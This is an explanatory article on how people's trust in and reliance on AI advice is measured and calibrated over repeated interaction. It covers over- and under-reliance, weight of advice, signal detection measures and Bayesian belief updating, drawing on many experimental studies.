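# Iterative human-AI collaboration and the calibration of trust over repeated interaction

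## What it means for trust in an AI to be calibrated

A person's trust in an AI system is calibrated when they expect it to be right as often as it actually is. If a radiologist believes that a program reads nine scans in ten correctly, and it does, her trust is calibrated. If the program reads only six in ten correctly, she trusts it too much. The idea comes from research on autopilots and industrial control systems. Psychologists and computer scientists now apply it to diagnostic software, coding assistants and chatbots.

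Most people who use AI systems use them repeatedly, and each use is a chance to learn how good the system is. It is hard to tell whether people take that chance, and whether it improves their decisions, without first distinguishing several things that people conflate in everyday talk about "trusting AI".

### Trust and reliance

Trust is an attitude, a person's expectation that the AI will be right or helpful. Reliance is behaviour, meaning whether the person accepts, changes or rejects the AI's output, or hands over the task altogether. This distinction owes much to Lee and See's 2004 review. *Trust in automation* describes how beliefs about a machine shape an attitude towards it, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to action if circumstances allow.

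How much people rely on an AI often doesn't match how much they trust it, because circumstances also affect what they do. Suppose a claims handler at an insurance company has forty files to clear by five o'clock, and a program recommends paying or refusing each one. She thinks the program is poor, but checking a single file properly takes twenty minutes, so she follows its recommendations all afternoon. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, conclude that trust is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance when time pressure, perceived risk or self-confidence also affects the decision. Lack of time can also prevent reliance. Lee and See mention operators who trust an automatic system and intend to use it, but don't have time to switch it on.

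Trust and reliance tend to go together, but only moderately. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compared participants' answers to a questionnaire about trusting and believing an AI with how often they followed its advice. It reports a correlation of 0.425, so the questionnaire accounted for about 18% of the variation in behaviour. A researcher who asks users every month how much they trust a system could therefore record a large change in attitude while the users' decisions stay much the same.

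### Where the idea came from

In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley named two opposite failures in how people use automation. Misuse is relying on automation too much, which can lead people to stop monitoring it properly. Later research on complacency addresses the same problem, defining complacency as checking less than is justified given the risk of error and the time and effort checking takes. Disuse is neglecting or underusing automation, and false alarms are a common cause.

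Lee and See give examples of both too much trust and too little. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. In paper mills, some operators rejected automatic controllers and lost much of the benefit of using them.

Lee and See connected these failures to trust. Trust that exceeds what a machine can do may lead to misuse, and trust that falls short may lead to disuse. Calibration is the match between trust and capability, and they trace the term to Muir in 1987 and Lee and Moray in 1994. On this account, a designer who makes people trust a system more does not necessarily help them.

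Their review also describes a lesser-known concept, specificity. A person's trust has high functional specificity if it matches the capabilities of the separate parts of a system, and high temporal specificity if it changes as those capabilities change from moment to moment. Someone with one fixed opinion of a chatbot may be right about its average performance but not know that it is much worse at arithmetic than at grammar.

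### The four outcomes

When a person receives advice that is either right or wrong, and either accepts or rejects it, four things can happen.

| | Person accepts the advice | Person rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice is right** | Appropriate acceptance | Under-reliance |
| **Advice is wrong** | Over-reliance | Appropriate rejection |

Over-reliance is accepting wrong output, and under-reliance is rejecting correct output. Both terms describe single acts, so one person can make many errors of both kinds in one afternoon. Telling that person to trust the system less would then prevent some errors and cause others.

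The table can only be used when there is a correct answer to check against, and much of what people ask chatbots has none. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, point out that a language model's output can be partly correct or a matter of opinion. If a user accepts a response with three accurate paragraphs and one false one, the case does not fit in any single cell. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) observes that personal and moral questions may have no single correct answer. This is one reason most of the precise evidence on reliance comes from narrow tasks such as classifying images or reviews.

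### Knowing the average and judging the case

Knowing when to trust an AI involves two skills, overall calibration and discrimination. Overall calibration is correctly estimating how accurate the AI is on average. Discrimination is judging case by case, so that one accepts the AI's right answers more often than its wrong ones. A person can estimate the AI's average accuracy correctly and still be no more likely to accept a right answer than a wrong one.

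Suppose an AI answers 100 two-option questions and gets 80 right. Its user knows this figure exactly, so her trust is perfectly calibrated overall. She accepts a random 80% of its answers and chooses the other option for the rest.

| | She accepts | She rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AI is right** | 64 | 16 | 80 |
| **AI is wrong** | 16 | 4 | 20 |

A user accepts 80 of an AI's 100 answers, and 80 of the 100 are right, so her rate of reliance matches the AI's accuracy. But she accepts only 64 of the right answers and rejects only 4 of the wrong ones, for a score of 68%. She would have scored 80% by accepting every answer.

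Schoeffer and colleagues give the general rule: if the AI is right with probability *p*, and a person accepts a share *a* of its answers without being able to tell right answers from wrong ones, the expected score is *ap* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *p*). In this example, the score is 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68. Whenever *p* is above one half, the score rises steadily with *a*, to a maximum of *p* when the person accepts every answer.

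A user who believes an AI is right 80% of the time should accept all of its answers, not 80% of them, if she can't tell the wrong ones from the right ones and would be right less often on her own. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) reach the same conclusion in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* by dividing AI errors into random and systematic ones. Random errors have no pattern, so the user should follow whichever is more accurate on average, herself or the AI. Judging case by case can help only when some errors are systematic, because she might then learn to recognise them.

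A second user might hold the same belief about the AI and also accept 80 answers, 76 right and 4 wrong. He would score 92%. The 24-point gap between the two users comes entirely from discrimination.

Signal detection theory, a set of tools for studying how well people tell a signal from noise, can quantify this. The hit rate is the share of right advice a person accepts, and the false alarm rate is the share of wrong advice they accept. Both rates are 80% for the first user, while the second user's are 95% and 20%. Discrimination, *d′*, is the distance between the two rates after converting each into standard deviations on a normal curve, so the first user's *d′* is zero. Response bias separately measures a person's general readiness to accept advice of any quality.

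Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, applied these tools to ten datasets with over 41,000 human judgments, on tasks from diagnosing skin lesions to spotting deepfakes. When people's first judgment differed from the AI's, they adopted its advice in 34% of cases where it was right and 20% of cases where it was wrong. Those rates give a *d′* of about 0.4, which means people told right advice from wrong better than chance, but poorly. They also strongly favoured keeping their own answer, although the AI was right in 77% of cases overall.

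The two weaknesses call for different remedies. In one of the datasets, people tried to detect fake hotel reviews. The AI was right 87% of the time, and unaided people were right 51% of the time. These people could have been much more accurate by accepting more of the AI's advice, even without getting better at telling good advice from bad.

A higher reliance score is not enough to show that people have become better at telling right advice from wrong. In a November 2026 experiment, *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, adding written explanations to AI advice raised a measure of appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But the explanations' effect on whether people accepted the advice did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice.

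### How researchers measure appropriate reliance

Researchers usually call the goal "appropriate reliance", but they have not agreed on how to measure it. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found three approaches to measuring it.

Ten of the studies take what the review calls the traditional view. They compare the final decision with the advice and fill in the four-outcome table. Another ten take the "appropriateness" view, which comes from Schemmer and colleagues. Participants answer alone, then see the advice, then give a final answer, and researchers count only the cases where the first answer and the advice differ. If the two agree, nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI or on herself. This yields two ratios:

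- *Relative AI reliance*: of the cases where the person was wrong at first and the AI was right, the share in which she switched.
- *Relative self-reliance*: of the cases where the person was right at first and the AI was wrong, the share in which she held firm.

The remaining two studies take the "dominance" view and assess whether the AI's influence helped or harmed. The two views use conflicting terms for the same behavior. Switching from a wrong answer to the AI's right one is "correct AI reliance" on the appropriateness view but "beneficial over-reliance" on the dominance view.

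The disagreement is substantive. Suppose the AI is again right in 80 of 100 two-option cases. A user working alone is right in 70, made up of 60 of the cases the AI gets right and 10 of the 20 it gets wrong. The user and the AI therefore disagree in 30 cases. The user switches to the AI's answer in 8 of the 20 disagreements where the AI is right, and in 3 of the 10 where it is wrong.

| | Wrong advice accepted | Right advice rejected |
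|---|---|---|
| **Traditional view** | 13 of 20 (65%) | 12 of 80 (15%) |
| **Appropriateness view** | 3 of 10 (30%) | 12 of 20 (60%) |

The user's behaviour is the same in both rows, but it looks far too credulous in the first and far too stubborn in the second. The traditional count includes 70 cases where the user and the AI independently gave the same answer, which was wrong in 10 cases and right in 60.

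*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes this kind of contradiction in published experiments. Human-AI teams often beat the human alone but lose to the AI alone, which suggests that people rely on the AI too little. Yet when researchers sort the errors, they find that most involve accepting wrong advice. The imaginary user fits this pattern. With the AI's help, the user is correct 75% of the time, compared with 70% for the user alone and 80% for the AI alone, and 13 of the 25 errors come from accepting wrong advice.

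Guo and colleagues propose defining the reliance level as the share of disagreements in which a person sides with the AI, and comparing it with the level a perfectly rational decision-maker would choose given the same information. The user sided with the AI in 11 of 30 disagreements. The AI was right in 20 of the 30, so a rational person who knew only that would have sided with it every time, and by this standard the user relied on it too little.

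The framework then splits the shortfall from the best achievable score into two parts. Reliance loss comes from siding with the AI too often or too rarely. Discrimination loss comes from siding with it in the wrong cases. This is the most informative of the approaches because it shows which problem a person has and how much each one lowers the score. It is also the most demanding, because researchers must work out what a rational person could have achieved. The framework changes the meaning of over-reliance from a single act to a rate of reliance that is too high.

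Twenty of the 22 studies in the review used some version of a procedure in which people give a first answer before seeing the AI's advice. Schoeffer and colleagues object that many real decisions include no independent human judgment before the AI gives its advice, and that people may cling to a first answer once they have given it. The procedure isolates the effect of advice, but it may therefore also make people less willing to change their answers than they would be at work.

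### Two kinds of repetition

Two of the gaps that Raees and Papangelis list concern repeated interaction. Most studies measure reliance in one-off interactions, so little is known about how it develops as people continue to use a system. Few studies let users contest or change the AI's advice.

The first gap is about many tasks with one system. A dermatologist who reads 500 skin lesions with the same program builds a record of its successes and failures in the cases where she learns the correct diagnosis. She can use that record to correct her estimate of the program's average accuracy. If its errors have a pattern, she may also learn which lesions to double-check.

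The second gap concerns many turns on one task. For example, a programmer asks a chatbot for code, questions a line, and gets a revised version with a justification. After five such exchanges, the programmer may have learned a good deal about this code but very little about how often the chatbot is right in general.

A month of ordinary chatbot use may involve dozens of tasks with several turns each. Experiments on single pieces of advice have neither repeated tasks nor multiple turns, so they give people no chance to learn about the adviser.

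## What one-shot advice experiments can and cannot show

Most of the evidence on how people rely on AI comes from experiments of that kind, known as one-shot advice designs. The name is slightly misleading, because one participant may make many decisions. In one face-matching experiment, each person judged 160 pairs of photographs with an AI's help, and nobody told them which answers were right. The extra pairs made the researchers' averages more precise, but participants learned little about the AI from them.

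### Own answer, advice, final answer

The usual procedure is the judge-advisor system, which Schultze, Stern and Schulz-Hardt (2025), in *Learning Processes in the Judge–Advisor System*, credit to Sniezek and Buckley (1995). A person, the "judge", answers alone, sees a recommendation from an "advisor" and then gives a final answer, which may be the same as the first. The earliest advisors were other people. Ibrahim and colleagues date the surge of experiments with AI advisors to around 2020.

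With yes-or-no questions, researchers simply count how often people switch. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) used the three steps this way and also asked participants how confident they were before and after the advice. With numerical estimates, researchers can measure how far a person moves:

weight of advice = (final answer − initial answer) / (advice − initial answer)

Suppose a woman guesses that a jar holds 40 coins, sees an AI's estimate of 60, and changes her guess to 55. Her guess has moved 15 coins across a gap of 20, so the weight of advice is 15/20, or 0.75. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and 1 means she adopted it completely. Occasionally someone moves past the advice, which gives a weight above 1. *Sleep Deprivation and Advice Taking* puts such cases at about 6% in the literature and follows the common practice of resetting them to 1. If the woman's first guess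 had also been 60, the denominator would be zero and the weight would be undefined.

A weight of 0.75 doesn't show whether she was wise to change her guess. The advice helped her a great deal if the jar holds 58 coins, but if it holds 41, she abandoned an excellent guess. The weight also doesn't measure trust directly, although *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* treats it as a behavioural measure of trust. Someone who thinks highly of an AI will still give its estimate little weight if she has just counted the coins herself.

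*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022), the largest summary of this research, covers 129 datasets with 17,296 participants. On average, people moved their estimates 32% of the way towards the advice when the adviser's description suggested it would be poor, 37% when the description was neutral and 48% when it suggested the advice would be good. When two independent estimates are equally accurate, it is usually best to go halfway, so people tend to move too little, which psychologists call egocentric discounting.

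In most of these experiments, the experimenter told participants about the adviser's quality, for instance by calling the adviser an expert or a novice. Bailey and colleagues note that people could instead form a view of an adviser over repeated meetings, but few of the experiments work that way. The experimenter's description was the only factor that independently predicted how much weight people gave to advice. This is good evidence of how people respond to a label, but little evidence of whether they would have worked out the adviser's quality for themselves.

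Average weights can also hide how people used the advice. In *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement*, family doctors gave an algorithm's estimates a mean weight of 0.54, but they ignored the advice completely in 29.0% of responses, so the mean does not show that they consistently split the difference. The estimated weight also depends on the method used. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), a forecasting study, reports a mean weight of 0.38 for one AI adviser after averaging within each participant and then across participants. Its alternative method, a single least-squares fit to all the rounds, gives more influence to rounds in which the advice was far from the first answer. For example, if a forecaster fully adopts advice that is 10 units from her first answer and ignores advice that is 100 units away, the average of her two weights is 0.5, but the least-squares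 estimate is about 0.01.

### Showing the advice from the start

Many experiments do not ask participants for a first answer and instead show the advice together with the problem. Much software also presents advice this way, but as Raees and Papangelis point out, without a first answer the researcher cannot record whether a participant switched after seeing the advice.

*AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) compared showing people an AI's verdict from the start with letting them ask for it. Participants decided whether two photographs showed the same man, with help from an AI that was right 92.5% of the time. In the first experiment, 80 people saw the verdict from the start for half of the pairs and had to press a key to see it for the other half. They pressed the key for 26.5% of those pairs. Overall accuracy did not differ measurably between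 the two arrangements. When the AI was right, people did slightly worse if they had to ask, mostly on pairs where they hadn't asked. When the AI was wrong, they did somewhat better if they had to ask, though that difference could have been chance.

In the last experiment, 86 people answered alone and saw the AI's verdict only if it contradicted them. When it did, they kept their answer 84% of the time if the AI was wrong, but also 41% of the time if it was right. The paper concludes from all its experiments that showing advice later can reduce over-reliance while increasing under-reliance, with no gain in overall accuracy compared with showing advice from the start.

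The detailed counts from the last experiment complicate this. As a share of all decisions, they were:

| | Advice from the start | Advice only after a contradiction |
|---|---|---|
| **Person rejected right advice** | 5.58% | 4.01% |
| **Person accepted wrong advice** | 2.12% | 0.90% |
| **Person had already made the AI's mistake alone** | Unknown | 1.92% |

Over-reliance and under-reliance were both lower with later advice, although later advice is supposed to increase under-reliance. Over-reliance fell from 2.12% of decisions with advice from the start to 0.90% with later advice, but this is partly because the researchers could not count the same cases in both conditions. With later advice, participants made the same mistake as the AI before seeing any advice in another 1.92% of decisions, so there was no contradiction and the program displayed nothing. Including those cases, participants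 ended up with the AI's wrong answer in 2.82% of decisions, more than with advice from the start. The 2.12% must also include some people who would have made the mistake without advice.

The same problem affects the evidence for under-reliance in this experiment. People who have already given the opposite answer are bound to agree with the AI less often than people who haven't answered yet. The first experiment is better evidence of under-reliance, because people in it sometimes went without correct advice that would have helped them.

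### Advice that is nearly always wrong

None of these tasks allowed a person to decline to answer. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) ran five experiments in which 3,132 people could always decline. Each person was asked the same six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Only some participants had access to a language model's answers. The researchers chose questions that this model almost always got wrong.

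After the first experiment, they showed recorded answers instead of querying the model live. The last three experiments also offered some participants money: 10 cents for a right answer, a loss of 10 cents for a wrong one, and nothing for declining. This is how often people declined to answer:

| Experiment | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| **1a: live AI on request** | 36% | 6% |
| **1b: recorded answers on request** | 44% | 3% |
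| **2: no money at stake** | 17% | 1% |
| **2: money at stake** | 21% | 2% |
| **3: no money at stake** | 32% | 2% |
| **3: money at stake, with reminders** | 41% | 8% |
| **4: AI answer shown automatically, no money** | 35% | 1% |
| **4: AI answer shown automatically, money** | 39% | 7% |

Without money at stake, people with AI were right 9.2% of the time, compared with 27.5% for people without it. In experiment 2, the only one to measure confidence, people with AI were also more confident, averaging 75.9 out of 100 compared with 29.6 for people without it.

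Under the payment rule, answering made sense only if a person had a better than even chance of being right. In experiment 2, people with AI and money at stake were right on 17% of questions and declined 2%, so they got about 81% wrong and lost an average of roughly 6 cents per question. People without AI lost about 1 cent. Still, participants with money at stake asked for the AI's answer 4.93 times out of six, compared with 5.44 without it, and got more questions right, so they were able to hold back from the AI when they had a reason to.

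Marcoccia and colleagues chose questions on which the AI's advice was nearly always wrong, so participants gained almost nothing by following it. This let the researchers separate the effect of having an answer available from the benefit of having a good one. If the AI had usually been right, a participant who stopped answering "I don't know" and took its answer would have been behaving sensibly, and the researchers couldn't have told sensible delegation from a loss of judgement.

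Because almost none of the advice was right, the experiments can't measure discrimination or under-reliance. They also can't tell us how often people over-rely in ordinary use, which depends on how often the AI is wrong there. And the participants may have had good reason to expect right answers. When the researchers put the same questions to three leading models in July 2026, all three got one wrong but were frequently right on the others. Participants never saw the name of the model they were using. Someone who had learned from experience that chatbots are good at film trivia would have been reasonable to trust the advice, even though it was wrong.

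They also had little opportunity to discover the mistake. They answered only six questions, and the published procedure includes no step at which they learned the correct answers. According to the paper, it is untested whether people give up "I don't know" to the same degree when the AI is usually right.

### When deferring pays

People may also follow an AI that they know to be worse than they are, if thinking costs more than it earns. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, show this with a simple model. A person can accept the AI's answer or solve the problem herself. A right answer earns a reward *r*, a wrong one costs a penalty *q*, and solving the problem costs effort worth *e*. Let *A* be the AI's chance of being right and *H* hers. Then her expected payoffs are:

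- Accepting: *Ar* − (1 − *A*)*q*
- Solving: *Hr* − (1 − *H*)*q* − *e*

Accepting is at least as good whenever *A* ≥ *H* − *e*/(*r* + *q*). The last term is the largest gap in accuracy that she can rationally tolerate to save herself the effort. If the reward and penalty are 10 pence each and the effort is worth 4 pence, the gap is 4/20, or 20 percentage points. Someone who is right 80% of the time should then defer to an AI that is right 65% of the time, because she expects 3 pence from accepting and 2 pence from solving.

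Her trust in this example is perfectly calibrated, because she knows both accuracy rates exactly, yet she still accepts wrong answers that she would probably have avoided by working alone. More experience with the AI would not help her, because she defers when the effort of solving a problem is large relative to the stakes. A bonus for solving problems correctly could help. In the model, a bonus of *e*/*H*, here 5 pence, cancels the effect of effort.

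Holstein and colleagues tested bonuses on 180 people, who had five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted images. Each image appeared with the AI's answer and a rough indication of its confidence. One group earned 6 pence for every right answer. A second group earned 3 pence, plus a 3-pence bonus if they chose to solve the image themselves. The third group also earned 3 pence, but their bonus was 6 pence and was available only when the AI's confidence was low.

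| | No bonus | Bonus on every image | Bonus when AI confidence was low |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Accepted the AI's answer without solving** | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| **Accuracy** | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| **Accuracy where people outperform the AI** | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |

Payment greatly changed how much participants relied on the AI but barely changed overall accuracy, partly because they gamed the bonus. When the bonus was available on every image, they chose to solve and then entered the AI's answer 45.4% of the time, compared with 17.3% in the group without a bonus. Some of these matches were presumably honest agreement, but participants also wrote that they went through the motions of solving to collect the money.

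Both bonuses also made people accept the AI's advice less often on images where it was better than humans, a pattern the paper calls under-reliance. Accuracy on those images still rose, so many participants must have reached the right answer themselves or copied it. The more useful result is the 7.4-point gain on images where people outperform the AI, which appeared only with the targeted bonus.

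This makes a single acceptance rate hard to interpret. A rate of 50% might reflect what participants think of the AI, how much they dislike the task, or time pressure. The same people could look credulous under one payment rule and sceptical under another.

### Isolating a cause and missing a change

The payment experiment also shows that one-shot designs can isolate a single cause. Researchers randomly assigned participants to groups, and every group had the same images, advice and time limit, so the large differences in reliance came from the pay. If participants had already used the AI at work for a month, their different histories of successes and failures with it would have made the effect of pay harder to see. For similar reasons, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, used a single accept-or-reject choice on each task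 so that editing and back-and-forth wouldn't obscure the link between belief and reliance.

A one-shot design can't show a change within a person, even when it is described in terms that suggest one. *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (2026) uses "trust recalibration" for a difference in reported trust, after a single interaction, between people who saw an error and people who didn't. That comparison can show that an error affects trust, but not whether the effect lasts until the next task or how the same person would respond to a tenth error.

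Two people who start using the same AI on the same day might each accept a wrong answer on the first task. A one-shot experiment would record two identical cases of over-reliance. By the twentieth task, however, one might accept only 10% of the AI's wrong answers and the other 90%, perhaps because the first has learned where the AI fails and the second has stopped checking its answers. A forecast based only on the first task would be the same for both people, so it would be wrong for at least one of them.

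Even the 10% figure could come from someone who has learned to recognise errors and still accepts most right answers, or from someone who now rejects nearly everything. To tell which, researchers would also have to track how the person responds to right answers.

Reliance can also change for reasons unrelated to the AI's accuracy. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, asked people to make a series of personal finance decisions with AI advice and never told them whether they or the AI had been right. Among participants who considered themselves knowledgeable, acceptance fell as the decisions went on, even though all the advice was appropriate. The researchers attribute the fall to the accumulating effort of comparing each recommendation with one's own view. Measuring only the first decision would have overstated how much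 these participants later relied on the AI.

The user may also become better at the task. Schultze and colleagues asked people to estimate distances between European capitals and gave some of them earlier participants' estimates as advice. Across three experiments, people's first answers to new problems tended to improve after they had received advice, particularly good advice. The usual measures don't capture this benefit because they only compare the first and final answers to the same problem. People whose own estimates have improved also need the adviser less, which changes how much reliance is appropriate.

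### Overstated or understated?

If people change with experience, one-shot studies could either underestimate or overestimate effects in ordinary use. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) describe both possibilities for research on persuasion in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*. Short experiments may underestimate an AI's influence if repeated use makes people trust it more. They may overestimate it if people are good at judging a system's competence but have no time to do so during the experiment. There is the same disagreement about over-reliance.

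The argument that one-shot studies overstate over-reliance runs as follows:

1. Users meet the same system often.
2. These meetings reveal how accurate it is.
3. Users update their beliefs accordingly.
4. Their reliance follows their beliefs.
5. Therefore, experienced users accept fewer wrong answers than participants in one-shot studies.

Usage records could show how often people return to the same system with tasks similar enough for one to teach them something about the next, if the records include enough detail about the tasks. It is harder to find out whether users learn how accurate the system is from this repeated use. Researchers would need to know how often users discover the correct answer, and whether the errors they discover are typical of the system's errors. A programmer notices when code crashes, but may never notice when it produces a wrong total. If users mostly find the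 obvious errors, they will overestimate the system's accuracy however long they use it.

To test whether users update their beliefs, researchers need to ask for those beliefs before and after each outcome and compare the change with what the evidence warrants. They also need to measure reliance separately, because people may change their beliefs without changing what they do. The person in the payment example already knew how accurate the AI was and still deferred to it.

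The conclusion also doesn't follow from the premises. Suppose an AI is right 80% of the time and its user, working alone, is right 60% of the time. She can't tell its wrong answers from its right ones. At first she is suspicious and accepts half of its answers. After a month she knows how accurate it is and accepts all of them, which is her best policy. Every premise holds, but she now accepts all of the AI's wrong answers instead of half. For learning to reduce over-reliance, users must find out that the system is worse than they thought, or learn to recognise the cases in which it fails. Evidence that their beliefs about its average accuracy improve would not be enough to show that over-reliance falls.

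The opposing argument, that one-shot studies understate over-reliance, is shorter:

1. Trust grows with use.
2. It grows whatever the system's accuracy.
3. As trust grows, people check less.
4. Therefore, experienced users accept more wrong answers than participants in one-shot studies.

To show that trust grows, researchers must measure the same people over time and keep track of those who leave. If disappointed users give up on a system, average trust among the remaining users will rise even if nobody's opinion has changed. To show that trust grows regardless of accuracy, researchers must also randomly assign people to better and worse versions of an AI and find that trust rises in both groups. If it rises only among people with the better version, they are learning, which supports the rival argument.

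The claim about checking needs direct evidence of what people do, such as how long they spend on an answer, whether they open its sources, or whether they test the code. Studies often lack these records. Marcoccia and colleagues, for instance, did not record whether participants looked up answers elsewhere. A fall in checking would not by itself show complacency, because checking a reliable system less can be a sensible use of time. It also might not let more errors through, if the earlier checks had rarely caught any. To measure this, researchers would need to plant errors, or find real ones, and count how many of those errors people accept early and late in their use of the system.

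The two arguments conflict mainly over whether trust responds to accuracy, but each could be right about different people, as with the users who end up at 10% and 90%. Both also depend on reliance changing because trust changes, but the finance experiment suggests that people may also tire of evaluating advice.

### The limits of repeated designs

Testing these premises requires experiments in which the same person uses the same AI repeatedly and researchers measure how her behaviour changes. But these experiments differ from ordinary use because of the same features that make them easy to interpret.

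The study by Biswas and colleagues had 240 participants, who each made ten decisions on grammar, ten on travel planning and ten on questions about images. The researchers scripted the AI's answers so that its accuracy stayed fixed within each kind of task, and after every decision they told the participant whether the AI had been right. They could therefore compare a participant's belief about the AI's accuracy with its actual accuracy at every step. A commercial chatbot's accuracy is not fixed in this way, because it varies with the question and the company may replace the model from one week to the next.

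Instant feedback is just as unusual at work. Wolczynski and colleagues point out that doctors often never learn how a diagnosis turned out, and that financial advisers may wait months or years to see the result of an investment. An experiment with feedback after every decision shows what people can learn under favourable conditions, but they may learn much less from the same number of decisions at work.

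The stakes are also small, often a few pence or cents for each answer. In the model of Holstein and colleagues, a person will give up *e*/(*r* + *q*) in accuracy to save effort, so low stakes make deferring more attractive. If the effort is still worth 4 pence but a correct answer gains £10 and a wrong one loses £10, the accuracy a person will give up falls from 20 percentage points to 0.2. Laboratory studies do not necessarily exaggerate deference, though, because checking a legal document or a scan also takes far more effort than looking at a blurred photograph.

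Most sessions last minutes. Jones and colleagues found conversations more persuasive than static hints, and conversation is a richer form of contact. But each participant had only five conversations of up to five minutes, or at most 25 minutes with an assistant. People can revise a first impression in that time, but they are unlikely to form a work habit, lose a skill through lack of practice, or get bored with checking the assistant's answers, as someone might after six months.

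Finally, researchers who collect repeated data can still miss changes over time if they report only averages. Suppose one group's acceptance of wrong answers falls steadily from 90% to 10% over 20 tasks, while another group's rises from 10% to 90%. Both groups average 50%, so the averages would show no difference between them.

Averaging can also misrepresent how people learn. In *The Belief Update Gate* (2026), Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju reanalysed the data from their experiment, comparing changes in reported belief with a benchmark based on Bayes' rule. A slope of 1 means that beliefs changed as much as the evidence warranted. After feedback, 67.3% of the reports did not change at all, and the slope among those that did was 0.949. The slope for all reports together was 0.494, which makes it look as if people respond to each outcome about half as strongly as they should.

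Selecting only the reports that changed raises that higher figure, so it doesn't show that people are nearly ideal learners some of the time. Participants may also have changed their minds slightly without bothering to enter a new report. The reanalysis does establish that the average of about one half describes few individual responses. A person who moves halfway after every outcome can produce the same slope as one who moves all the way after every other outcome, and telling them apart would require each person's separate responses, in order.

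## How people update when they learn whether the AI was right

The argument that experience reduces over-reliance assumes that people change their minds when they see an AI succeed or fail. Researchers can test this most directly by telling people the correct answer after each decision (ground-truth feedback). They also need a standard for how much a belief should change, because someone who becomes only slightly more doubtful after seeing an AI make a mistake may be stubborn or may be responding correctly.

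### How far a belief should move

The usual standard comes from Bayes' rule, the formula in probability theory for revising a belief in light of evidence. For an AI whose accuracy stays the same, the rule reduces to a weighted average:

belief after feedback = (*S* × prior + *c*) / (*S* + *c* + *f*)

A person's prior is what she believed about the AI's accuracy at the start. Since then she has seen *c* correct answers and *f* wrong ones. Her prior has strength *S*, meaning that she starts as if she had already watched the AI answer *S* questions.

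Suppose a user initially believes that the AI is right 70% of the time, and her belief carries as much weight as *S* = 10 past answers. If the AI then gets 3 answers right and 7 wrong, her new belief should be (7 + 3)/20, or 50%. If *S* is 30, it should be (21 + 3)/40, or 60%.

A person with the stronger prior may have used similar systems for years, in which case ten answers shouldn't change her mind much. But a researcher who assumed that her *S* was 10 would expect her belief to fall by 20 points, see it fall by 10, and conclude that she was updating at half the proper rate. The researcher would wrongly diagnose conservative updating, which means changing a belief in the right direction but by less than the evidence warrants.

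Biswas and colleagues therefore tried to measure *S* for each person. Before each task, they asked participants how likely the AI would be to get the following answer right if its next answer were correct, and how likely if its next answer were incorrect. According to the formula, the two replies should differ by 1/(*S* + 1). If someone with a prior of 70% says she would move to 73% or 64%, the gap is 9 points and *S* is about 10. If she says 71% or 68%, the gap is 3 points and *S* is about 32.

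This benchmark compares people's reactions with the reactions they predicted. That is fairer than assuming the same *S* for everyone, but people may predict badly. Someone who overestimates how much one mistake would shake her trust will get too low an *S*. Her benchmark changes will then be too large, and she will look conservative when her actual changes are smaller.

### Half the expected change

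The AI in this experiment was right on 30% of the grammar questions, 60% of the travel-planning questions and 90% of the questions about images. Participants made ten decisions per task. After each one, they rated the AI's chance of being right next time from 0 to 100, which gave 7,200 ratings in all.

On average, people moved their ratings in the right direction but only about half as far as the benchmark. The slope was 0.52 when Biswas and colleagues kept only people whose hypothetical replies passed strict checks, and 0.47 under looser checks. Some people gave replies that made no sense, such as saying they would trust the AI more after a mistake. Assigning some of these people an *S* of 5, 10 or 20 also gave slopes between 0.47 and 0.49. The result therefore doesn't depend on which of these values is used, but it does depend on how well everyone else predicted their own reactions.

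People stayed miscalibrated partly because they updated slowly and partly because they had seen too few answers to outweigh their priors. Suppose the person with a prior of 70% and an *S* of 10 does the grammar task, where the AI was right 30% of the time. After ten answers, a perfect Bayesian with her prior would believe the AI was right 50% of the time, and someone who moved half as far would believe 60%. The slower updater would overestimate the AI's accuracy by 30 points, 20 of which would remain even with perfect updating. A perfect Bayesian would need about 30 answers to get within 10 points of the true accuracy and about 70 to get within 5.

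People's priors therefore matter a great deal in short encounters. Before the experiment, participants filled in a questionnaire about their general willingness to trust automation. Each extra point on its five-point scale was associated with a prior about 8 points higher, so two people three points apart on the scale would typically start 25 points apart. People who scored higher on AI literacy also had higher priors, which did not help them on the grammar task.

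### From one task to the next

Participants also carried their beliefs from task to task. A participant who finished one task with a belief 10 points higher than another's tended to start the next about 3 points higher, or about 4 in a simpler statistical model. Biswas and colleagues treat any carry-over as irrational because they consider the tasks unrelated.

That standard seems too strict. Participants couldn't know that the researchers had fixed the AI's accuracy separately for each task. An AI that keeps failing at grammar might be poor in general, and anyone who suspects this has reason to expect worse travel plans from it.

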